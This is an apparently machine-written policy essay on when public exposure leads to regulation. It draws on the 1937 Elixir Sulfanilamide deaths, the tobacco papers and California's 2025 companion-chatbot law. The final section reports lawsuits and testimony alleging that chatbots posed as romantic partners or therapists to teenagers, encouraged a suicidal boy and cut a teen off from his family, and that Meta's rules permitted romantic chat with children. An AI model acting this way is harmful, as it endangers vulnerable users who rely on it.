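# The conditions under which exposure has led to regulation, and how far frontier AI meets them

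## How exposure leads to regulation and the four conditions it has needed

Some industries have come under binding rules because a journalist or an insider revealed what a company knew or had done. Could leaks, insider accounts and reporting also force binding rules on frontier artificial intelligence (AI)? An *exposure* occurs when an insider, a reporter, a court or an official reveals to the public facts about a company's conduct or risks. *Exposure-driven regulation* is a binding rule or new regulatory power that passed in good part because of an exposure. In the United States, such regulation followed the deaths from a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937 and the release of the tobacco industry's internal papers in the 1990s. Four conditions recur in such episodes: identifiable victims, damning internal documents, a regulator with standing authority, and a harm that lay people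 can understand.

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write prose, program computers and carry out long tasks for users. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Few companies can pay for the computing power this takes. Developers test their models before release and largely decide how much outsiders learn of the results. Much of the knowledge about the dangers is therefore held by a few private companies, which is one reason people who want regulation look to insiders. AI has already harmed particular people, but the gravest harms that developers and their critics discuss, such as an AI system that its developer cannot stop, are still mostly forecasts, which are hard to expose.

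### From a published fact to a rule

The process starts when a fact that a company held privately reaches the public. The fact may be years old, as long as voters and officials did not know it. Attention then has to spread beyond the first report, as other outlets repeat the story and constituents raise it with politicians. Next, people have to hold the company responsible. They may not, because most harms can be blamed on something else (the user, a parent, a careless employee, bad luck), and the company will usually suggest one of these. An official or legislator then has to act, whether by opening an investigation under an existing statute, filing a lawsuit as attorney general or introducing a bill. Finally, the rule has to pass while people are still paying attention. An exposure can fail to produce regulation at any of these steps, and one that fails late may look like a success for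 months.

Political scientists have studied how attention leads to law mostly by looking at disasters. A *focusing event*, a term that goes back to John Kingdon, is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined the term more narrowly. Under his definition, the event must do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of the event at the same time. An oil spill meets this last requirement on its own, but a slow harm inside a private company needs an exposure, through which everyone learns on one day of something that may have gone on for years.

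Many focusing events change nothing. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a review of the research, they can open a "window of opportunity" for policy change, but they work differently at different times and in different fields.

That window is also Kingdon's idea. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that Kingdon described three independent streams in the political system. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should address. The policy stream holds proposals that specialists have already worked out. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and who holds which office. A *policy window* is the short period when all three line up and somebody can push a proposal through. Exposure works mainly on the problem stream. It does not draft a bill or change who chairs the committee, so a leak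 is much more likely to lead to regulation if a draft law is already circulating. Exposure also needs an advocate, a role that *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* assigns to "policy entrepreneurs", who put the meaning of an event into a story and use it to argue for changes that would prevent another.

Exposure may move legislators because it informs voters who otherwise have little reason to follow regulation. A single vote almost never decides an election, so it is not worth a voter's time to study an issue like railway rates, which the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. A railway company, however, has every reason to study them and to lobby. Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2013) argue in *Media versus Special Interests* that commercial media partly correct this imbalance by mixing news with entertainment, because people who would never read a regulatory report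 will read about a scandal. They find that the muckrakers, the investigative magazines of the early twentieth century in the United States, affected how representatives and senators voted on regulatory questions. This finding is more useful here than most of the research on public feeling because it measures votes in Congress. But it covers only one country and one period, and a shift in votes does not always produce a law.

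More recent votes fit the same account. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2020) examined 425 roll calls in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2014. When the interests of long-term campaign donors conflicted with those of constituents, representatives tended to side with the donors, and did so more when unrelated news had drawn attention away from politics. Because the representatives did not cause that news, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation would be. The paper found little evidence that anyone timed sensitive votes for the days just after a distraction. A bill that an industry dislikes therefore faces more resistance in the House when public attention has moved elsewhere, even if nobody planned the timing.

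### The four conditions

An *identifiable victim* is a named person or organisation that the product or company has harmed. Such a victim helps draw attention to the harm and, to some extent, helps settle who is to blame.

The psychological evidence for it comes from experiments on giving. In Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), participants who had kept their money could share it with others who had lost theirs. They knew the recipients only by number, but gave more when the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than when they had yet to draw it. An appeal to house a needy family likewise raised more if the charity had already chosen the family, though donors learned nothing about the family in either case.

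The best-known numbers come from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). In one experiment, 121 people at a Pennsylvania university each received five one-dollar bills for filling in a survey, and then a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture gave $2.83 on average. People who read statistics about hunger among millions of Africans gave $1.17. When the letter began with a short lesson on this discrepancy, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36 and gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. In another experiment, with 159 people, the averages were $2.38 for Rokia, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 for a letter with both. Taken at face value, these results suggest that reporters should lead with one family and be careful about adding the count of thousands.

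The effect should not be taken at face value, because it has held up badly. Gilad Feldman, whose team has tried to repeat several of these experiments, set out the record in a signed peer review. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which is very small. In one of the strongest studies in the pool, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier, Feldman and a colleague then corrected the pooled result for publication bias, the tendency of positive findings to be published more easily than null ones, and the correlation fell to 0.002. They also reran the Rokia research in a modified form. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the result as a failed replication. Identifying the victim explained practically none of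 the variation in donations, with 0.3% as the upper end of the estimate. A separate replication of another classic experiment, with 1,835 American participants, found that neither identifying the victims nor showing one sick child instead of eight made people willing to give more. Those participants were dividing imaginary money, which is not the same as having five real dollars in hand, but a sample of that size would have detected even a weak effect.

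So the laboratory evidence for this condition is poor, but there is a more practical reason to keep it. A named person or family can sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records. They can also testify to a committee or give an interview, and a journalist can check their story. These effects don't depend on whether a photograph increases donations, and the giving experiments didn't measure them.

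A *damning internal document* is a company record showing that the company knew of a danger and hid, denied or played it down. It helps settle blame. Without one, a company can say that nobody could have known, and outsiders will have trouble proving otherwise. A record of knowledge alone is not enough, because it may show only that the safety staff were doing their jobs. A warning that the company published does not count either, which matters for AI because frontier developers discuss the dangers of their products in public more than most other industries have.

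The evidence for this condition is mostly historical, but one experiment is relevant. Small and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which people felt more anger towards an identified wrongdoer than towards an unidentified one, and punished the identified one more harshly. A memo with a letterhead and a date would seem to identify a wrongdoer very clearly. But Feldman suspects that research on identified offenders may have the same problems as research on identified victims, so the study is only weak evidence.

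*Standing authority* is the legal power a public body already has, when the exposure comes, to demand information, impose penalties or restrict a product. It helps officials take up a legal instrument, and do so before attention fades. An official who has the power can open an inquiry the same week, and the inquiry can turn up new facts that keep the story in the news. If nobody has it, a legislature must first create it, which takes drafting, hearings, lobbying and votes, all inside Kingdon's window. New law can still be useful, because an agency may have enough power to investigate a product but not to keep it off the market, and a well-timed exposure may lead the legislature to grant that further power.

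A *graspable harm* is one that people without technical training can picture and link to its cause. Such a harm helps draw attention, and the link to its cause helps people settle who is to blame.

*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, drew together surveys in which lay people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how voluntary the risk is and how well science understands it. Most of the ratings reduced to two factors. One, which Slovic called dread, combines a feeling of having no control with the potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to do their damage. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths more closely than lay people's did. In one comparison of 30 activities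 and technologies, a group of students and a group from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Dread, then, supports the condition fairly well, but unfamiliarity could count for or against it. Slovic argued that even a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause great alarm, because people read it as a sign of worse to come. If so, unfamiliarity makes an exposure more effective. Yet reporters have little to put in a headline when nobody can observe or describe the hazard. Both points can hold if a hazard can be graspable without being familiar. Few people can explain radiation, but most can picture a reactor accident and would know what to blame for the sickness that followed.

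The tests below apply to the moment of the exposure. If a lawsuit brings out documents two years later, that is a new exposure, and the tests apply to it separately.

| Condition | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | The public knows at least one harmed person or organisation by name, and there is specific evidence tying the harm to the product or company | The victims are real but anonymous, or there is a named victim but little evidence of what caused the harm | The harm lies in the future, or is known only as a statistic |
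| Damning internal document | The public can read a company record, whole or in quotation, that shows both knowledge of a danger and an effort to hide, deny or play it down | The record shows knowledge but no concealment, or an insider describes a record that the public cannot read | There is only opinion, outside research or what the company itself chose to publish |
| Standing authority | A public body already has power to demand information, impose penalties or restrict the product, and the power covers the conduct at issue | The power covers only part of the conduct, is in serious legal doubt or has not yet taken effect | No public body can act until a legislature passes a new law |
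| Graspable harm | A news report can state the harm and its cause in a sentence or two without a technical term | People can picture the harm but not how the product causes it, or the reverse | Both the harm and its cause need technical explanation |

Deciding which cases belong in the middle column takes some judgement. For example, a company will nearly always dispute that it caused a harm, so a bare denial is not enough to move a case out of the first column.

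### A pattern drawn from successes

The main weakness of this pattern is that the four conditions come from exposures that led to regulation, and successes alone cannot show that a condition is necessary. Suppose nine in ten of all exposures that reach the national news have a named victim. Then about nine in ten of the successful ones would have one too, even if the name made no difference. To find out whether a condition matters, one has to know how often it was also present in exposures that did not lead to regulation, and people forget those.

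The successes people remember are also a skewed sample. Historians and journalists retell episodes with a grieving family and an incriminating memo because they make good stories. A technical disclosure that led an agency to tighten a rule, with no visible victim, may have been just as effective but left little record outside the agency's files. The conditions also tend to occur together. Victims sue, lawsuits bring out documents, and documents make a harm easier to explain, so even a long list of successes might not show which of the four conditions led to regulation.

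Better evidence has to come from cases chosen because an exposure took place, whether or not a rule followed. Birkland did something like this for disasters, including both policy failures and successes. A condition is not necessary if a binding rule passes in response to an exposure that lacked it, and the four together are not sufficient if an exposure meets them all and no rule follows. The AI exposures of 2024 to 2026 can supply cases of both kinds, since some had a clear legal result and others had very little. However, they are few and recent. Legislatures can take years to act, so the lack of a rule by December 2026 is weaker evidence of failure for an exposure from that autumn than for one from the spring of 2024.

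## Two historical cases: Elixir Sulfanilamide and the tobacco papers

In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) new power over drugs, less than nine months after doctors first reported that Elixir Sulfanilamide was killing their patients. The press began to report on a cigarette maker's secret papers in May 1994, but Congress took another 15 years to give the FDA power over tobacco. Cigarettes had killed far more people than the elixir, and the tobacco papers were far more damning than anything inspectors found at the elixir's maker. Neither the size of the harm nor the strength of the evidence can explain why the drug law came so much sooner.

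### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 to 1938

The drug law in force in 1937 dated from 1906. It dealt with adulterated and mislabelled goods and did not require anyone to test a new medicine for safety before selling it. Junod recounts in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) that Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who had campaigned for the law, thought chemists would find violations by testing products and offenders would correct them once somebody explained the problem.

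In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Doctors already used the drug safely in tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The first of 633 shipments went out in early September.

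On October 11 the American Medical Association (AMA) heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients had died after taking the elixir. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the AMA warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on October 14. When its inspectors reached Bristol, they found that the company already knew about the deaths and had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA made the company send stronger telegrams and assigned nearly all of its own 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the elixir. With help from state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

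Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. An early account, David Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, put the toll lower, at no fewer than 73 and perhaps over 90. Cavers was a law professor who had helped draft the reform bill then before Congress.

The FDA had only weak legal authority over the product. It made 25 seizures, all for misbranding, because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine points out, the agency would have had no charge to bring. The FDA's standing authority was therefore only partial, but it still helped. Its inspectors could trace the bottles and document the deaths, and anyone could see that the legal basis for the seizures was absurd. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA and was already pressing for a stronger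 law, publicly called the charge "technical and trivial".

The case had no important damning internal document. The nearest thing was the first batch of telegrams, which played down the danger, but they came after most of the harm, and the argument for a new law did not depend on them. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, said that he and his chemists could not have foreseen the results and denied any responsibility. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic, and a few animal tests would have confirmed it. But he was right that the company had no legal duty to look, and this defence strengthened the case for creating one. Reformers wanted to make companies find out whether their drugs were dangerous, so they did not need to prove that a company had hidden what it knew.

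The victims did matter, though officials had to bring them to the public's attention. One mother wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about her daughter Joan, who had died screaming in pain, and begged him to stop such sales. In November the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture, which then included the FDA, for a full account of the deaths. The department's report used a letter and a photograph, as Gaw notes in *Drugs that will take little lives*. The deaths had received limited coverage until then because most of the victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored, according to an Asterisk review of *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA. The report instead drew attention to a young white girl. Since 34 of the 105 dead were children, at most about two-thirds of the victims can have been men, but the point about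 whom newspapers noticed does not depend on the exact share.

### What the deaths added to the law

Senator Royal Copeland of New York had introduced the reform bill on June 12, 1933. Cavers explains that it was still pending four years later because nearly every congressional district had some business that it affected, and newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising revenue. The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, and that was because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Earlier exposures had not been enough to get it passed. A 1933 bestseller, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, attacked dangerous consumer products, and the FDA assembled an exhibit of harmful and occasionally lethal remedies that a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". The Senate passed versions of the bill in 1935 and March 1937, but the House and Senate could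 not agree on which agency should police advertising.

After the deaths, in a special session in late 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the Secretary of Agriculture had considered their safety. The Senate passed it without debate on May 5, 1938. A House committee then added a fuller version to the main bill. Both chambers had approved the final text by June 13, and Roosevelt signed it on June 25, which was 257 days after the first reports reached the AMA.

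Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) examines the 1938 Act in light of what scholars call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event stirs the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. Carpenter argues in a later book that this narrative overstates the role of catastrophe. According to Asterisk's summary of his account, the main driver of reform was the FDA itself, which worked with allies in Congress to shape the public story of the deaths and win powers it already wanted.

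Cavers's history supports part of this. Cavers thought there had seldom been reason since 1933 to doubt that some law would pass, and much of the bargaining in 1938 went on as if the deaths had not happened. That March, Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, as patent medicine makers wanted. Apple growers, who feared stricter limits on insecticide residues, persuaded the House to make the new law's regulations easier to challenge in court, and negotiators softened the clause at the end.

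But Cavers also held the deaths "directly responsible" for the clause on new drugs, and thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed the 1933 bill. This is hard to reconcile with Asterisk's statement that the FDA had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time. The agency may have wanted that power, but the bill its own officials helped write did not include it. Most likely, Congress would have passed a food and drug law sooner or later, and the deaths gave that law its most important provision. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) describes the result as a change in the agency's whole focus, which had mainly been policing. The new power was a veto, not a full approval system. *New Rules for New Drugs* explains that a company that had submitted safety data could start selling unless the FDA said no.

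### The tobacco papers, 1994 to 2009

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. On May 7 the New York Times reported on internal papers from one of those companies, Brown and Williamson, the American subsidiary of Britain's BAT Industries. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages. A few days after the report, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of them from an anonymous sender who signed as "Mr. Butts". Brown and Williamson sued to get the papers back and lost. The university put them online on July 1, 1995, and later that month the Journal of the American Medical Association published a set of articles analysing them.

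In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Scientists working for the parent group had studied nicotine's effects on the body, and in the 1960s their animal experiments confirmed that tobacco smoke contained substances that cause cancer. Executives considered giving the nicotine research to the committee preparing the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, but decided against it. That report, published in 1964, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer but called it a habit, not an addiction, and no Surgeon General officially corrected this until 1988. In 1985 a company lawyer marked research papers for removal from the files as "deadwood" and advised that nobody make notes about the removal. The papers therefore showed, in language anyone could understand, that the company knew about the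 dangers and concealed them.

Two of the other conditions were also present. Many victims could be identified by name. The family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who died of lung cancer in 1984, had won $400,000 from a cigarette maker in 1988 but lost it on appeal. The harm was also very familiar, because cigarette packets had carried a health warning since 1966. But the FDA's authority was in serious doubt, because the agency had told Congress for decades that it had no power over cigarettes sold without health claims.

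David Kessler, then head of the FDA, had suggested in February 1994, before the leak, that the agency might change its mind. The argument rested on the 1938 Act, passed after the elixir deaths. The Act covers products other than food that are "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", so the FDA had to show what cigarette makers intended. Internal papers about nicotine were good evidence of that intent. The agency proposed a rule in August 1995 and issued it in August 1996. The rule banned sales to people under 18 and vending machines in places minors could enter, and it restricted advertising that might reach them. Kessler had called smoking a "pediatric disease", and the focus on children made it harder for the industry to argue that smokers had chosen to smoke.

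The industry sued, and on March 21, 2000, the Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that the FDA had no such authority. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that tobacco was perhaps the most significant threat to public health in the country. But the 1938 Act would oblige the FDA to ban a product that it could not find safe, and Congress had passed six laws since 1965 on the premise that cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority therefore concluded that Congress had never meant the Act to cover cigarettes. The four dissenters thought the Act's wording and purpose plainly covered them. What Brown and Williamson knew in 1963 had no bearing on what powers Congress had given the FDA, so the leaked papers could not settle the case.

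Congress was the remaining route to regulation. In November 1994, six months after the leak, the Republicans won the House. Henry Waxman of California, who had called the tobacco executives to testify, lost the chair of the health subcommittee. Thomas Bliley, whose Virginia district was home to a large Philip Morris factory, became chair of the full committee. In 1998 Senator John McCain's bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco and raise the price of cigarettes passed in committee by 19 votes to 1. The companies spent about $40 million on advertisements against it, and in June its supporters won 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. The Senate approved FDA regulation by 78 to 15 in 2004, but House negotiators removed it from the final bill. In 2008 the House passed a similar bill under threat of a presidential veto, and the Senate did not take it up.

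The industry also argued, as Massengill could not, that smokers had read the warnings and smoked anyway. The papers weakened this defence by showing that the companies knew cigarettes were addictive while denying it in public. But people already knew that smoking caused disease, so the papers changed opinions of the companies much more than opinions of cigarettes. Tens of millions of Americans still smoked, and few politicians wanted to take a legal product away from them.

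### The states' lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

The states moved faster because they did not need a new law. On May 23, 1994, 16 days after the Times report, Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued the tobacco companies for what the state had spent treating sick smokers. Moore's office had been preparing the suit before the leak, so the report did not cause it, though his legal team had already obtained copies of Williams's papers. Because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker, the companies could not argue that it had chosen the risk.

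More than 40 states eventually sued. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately between July 1997 and May 1998, and Minnesota's case forced the industry to release tens of millions of further pages. On November 23, 1998, the remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement. The largest companies agreed to pay them about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and close the industry's research council. The settlement was a binding contract rather than regulation, and it gave no public body the power to set standards for what went into a cigarette. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws on the tobacco industry's history.

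President Barack Obama signed the law that did so, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, on June 22, 2009. It gave the FDA authority over tobacco and told it to reissue the 1996 rule with few changes. The Act can be traced fairly clearly to the papers. The federal government had sued the companies for fraud in 1999, a judge who relied heavily on their internal records ruled against them in 2006, and Congress cited that ruling in the text of the Act. But the politics had also changed. Democrats now held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, supported the bill, which forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero.

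### Which conditions were necessary

| Step | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Tobacco papers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | October 11, 1937: the AMA receives the first reports | May 7, 1994: the New York Times publishes its report |
| First official action | Within days: the FDA's search and seizures | 16 days: Mississippi's lawsuit |
| First proposed rule in response | About two months: Copeland's bill on new drugs | 15 months: the FDA's proposal |
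| Binding limits on the companies | Eight and a half months: the 1938 Act | Four and a half years: the settlement |
| New regulatory power | Eight and a half months: the 1938 Act | 15 years: the 2009 Act |

Congress acted in 1938 without a damning internal document, so regulation does not require one. The tobacco papers were most useful in court, where a judge or jury had to decide what a company knew or intended, and much less useful in Congress, where the companies' opponents needed 60 Senate votes.

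Both cases had named victims and a harm that was easy to grasp, so they cannot show whether either condition is necessary. An earlier poisoning shows that the two conditions together are not enough. In 1930, during Prohibition, thousands of Americans lost the use of their legs after drinking "jake", an alcoholic ginger extract that its makers had adulterated with a toxic chemical. The victims had a recognisable walk and an association that claimed 30,000 members. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, they asked for federal compensation and got none. Policy did not change. Two partners in a Boston firm received fines and probation, and one later went to prison. Many neighbours, and even some victims, thought the drinkers had brought it on themselves.

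People said much the same of smokers, but nobody could say it of a child whose doctor had prescribed a syrup for a sore throat. Whether people can blame the victims seems to matter more than how many victims there are or whether the public knows their names. The FDA's focus on minors and the states' decision to sue on their own behalf both got around this problem.

The effect of an exposure may depend on which public body has standing authority, and on whether that authority would survive a challenge in court. In 1937 the FDA had just enough power to collect the elixir, and the obvious weakness of that power helped it ask for more. In the tobacco case it tried to apply an old law to a new subject, and three and a half years after issuing its rule it had no more authority over tobacco than before. The state attorneys general, whose right to sue was less open to doubt, achieved more in less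 time.

A bill drafted in advance would be a fifth condition, and the history of drug law offers good evidence for it. The 1933 bill did not yet exist when jake crippled its victims in 1930, but in 1962 a reform bill that the FDA had helped write was already before the Senate, though it was failing there. That July the Washington Post reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market. Asterisk's review explains that the staff of the bill's sponsor had leaked the story. Congress passed the bill in October. Among other things, it required companies to show that their drugs worked, although, as *New Rules for New Drugs* points out, thalidomide's effectiveness had never been the issue. A bill that is ready when the exposure comes can determine both what the new law covers and how soon it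 passes.

Still, a draft bill is not enough. Congress had complete bills on FDA regulation of tobacco for at least 11 years before it passed one. A draft was not strictly necessary in 1937 either, since Copeland produced the new-drug clause within weeks and the Senate approved it without debate. The older bill helped because the clause could be added to it and it had already been through four years of bargaining. The clause also cost most drug makers little, since they could test their products and go on selling them, while any strong tobacco law threatened the industry's main product. A pending bill belongs on the list of conditions that help, especially when its sponsors have already settled the main disputes and the industry can accept the result.

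## Teenagers' deaths and companion chatbots

California regulated companion chatbots in October 2025, just under a year after the public learned that a 14-year-old had killed himself following months of conversation with one. Of the exposures in AI so far, this one looks most like the elixir deaths. A companion chatbot is an AI program that people talk to as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The best-known service, Character.AI, had more than 20 million users by mid-2025, and they spent an average of about two hours a day on it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025).

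### The first lawsuit and the first bill

Sewell Setzer III died in Florida on February 28, 2024. The public did not hear about his chatbot use until October 22, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Garcia, a lawyer, also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

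In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had presented itself to Sewell as a romantic partner and, another time, as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him to talk to a person. On his last night, he asked what it would think if he could "come home" to it right then, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king."

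Character Technologies said it cared deeply about its users' safety and asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Google argued that its roles as investor, cloud provider and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the harm (Insurance Journal, 2025).

California State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, 100 days after Garcia sued. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* gives the date as January 30, 2025. Garcia held a press conference with Padilla and testified for the bill at several hearings. By early July, the state Senate had passed the bill 28 to 5.

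### Meta's rules and the death of Adam Raine

Three further exposures or official actions followed in about a month. On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. One sentence read, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to the Reuters text carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The document was more than 200 pages long. In one of its examples, a chatbot was allowed to describe an eight-year-old's body as a "treasure", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

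Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages on children an error and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Within days, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri demanded every draft of the rules by September 19. "We intend to learn who approved these policies," Hawley (2025) wrote in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*. Meta later told its chatbots to avoid romantic talk and discussion of self-harm with teenagers.

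On August 26, Matthew and Maria Raine of Orange County, California, sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself in April at 16. They alleged that ChatGPT had cut Adam off from the people who loved him as he described his distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, and it extended the issue from companion chatbots such as Character.AI's to a frontier developer's general-purpose assistant, which people use for homework and programming.

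The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, responded on September 11 by ordering seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet (which owns Google), Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Five days later Hawley chaired the hearing at which Garcia testified, along with another mother, who appeared as Jane Doe, and Matthew Raine. Raine said in *Written Testimony* (2025) that ChatGPT had "spent months coaching [his son] towards suicide".

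By then both chambers had passed the final version of SB 243, the Assembly by 59 to 1 on September 10 and the Senate by 33 to 3 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, 48 days after the Raines sued and 356 days after Garcia did. The time from Garcia's suit to the signing was about three months longer than Congress had taken in 1937 and 1938.

There is good evidence that Sewell Setzer's death led to the law. Padilla cited it in the committee analysis as the event that made the danger clear, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) quotes Newsom on "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people. The August exposures probably mattered less than their timing suggests. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature after learning of Adam's death,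 but the bill had already passed the Senate easily, and the opposing votes there later fell only from five to three.

### What SB 243 requires

The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers any AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The test is what the system can do, so a general-purpose assistant may qualify even if nobody sells it as a companion. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets out these duties for operators, the companies that offer such chatbots in the state:

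- They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human.
- They may not let it talk to anyone unless they keep a protocol to stop it producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the details.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.
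- From July 1, 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

They must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The law gave no agency the job of approving or inspecting chatbots. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary of the results. It would also have required operators to take steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines also use to keep people engaged. Neither provision was in the bill by the final vote. According to a later California Legislature analysis, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost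 some supporters over the changes. Two trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had opposed the July version.

So legislators weakened the bill during the same two months that the news about chatbots and children was at its worst. They did add one protection, a clause on sexual content for minors, which was in the final version but not the July one. The report on Meta may have prompted the addition, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

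Adam Raine's parents had backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, according to ArcaMax. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. The legislature passed it within days of SB 243, which requires notices and hotline referrals, while the same victims were in the news. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day because, he said, the stricter bill might amount to a total ban on minors using such products.

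### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled that a chatbot caused either boy's death. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, decided only that most of the claims in Garcia's case could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

Conway ruled on two points that matter to other AI companies. On free speech, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but was "not prepared" to call those words speech "at this stage", according to the Associated Press account at the Free Speech Center. The second point was product liability. In American law the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, but courts have often treated software as a service, to which that rule does not apply. Conway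 held that the app was a product for claims that arose from its design, not from "ideas or expressions within the app", as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling. A parent could therefore sue over a missing age check but perhaps not over what a character said, though a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words.

No higher court reviewed the decision. On January 7, 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled several similar suits. Families received compensation sooner than they would have through a trial, but a trial might have made company records public, as Minnesota's tobacco case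 did.

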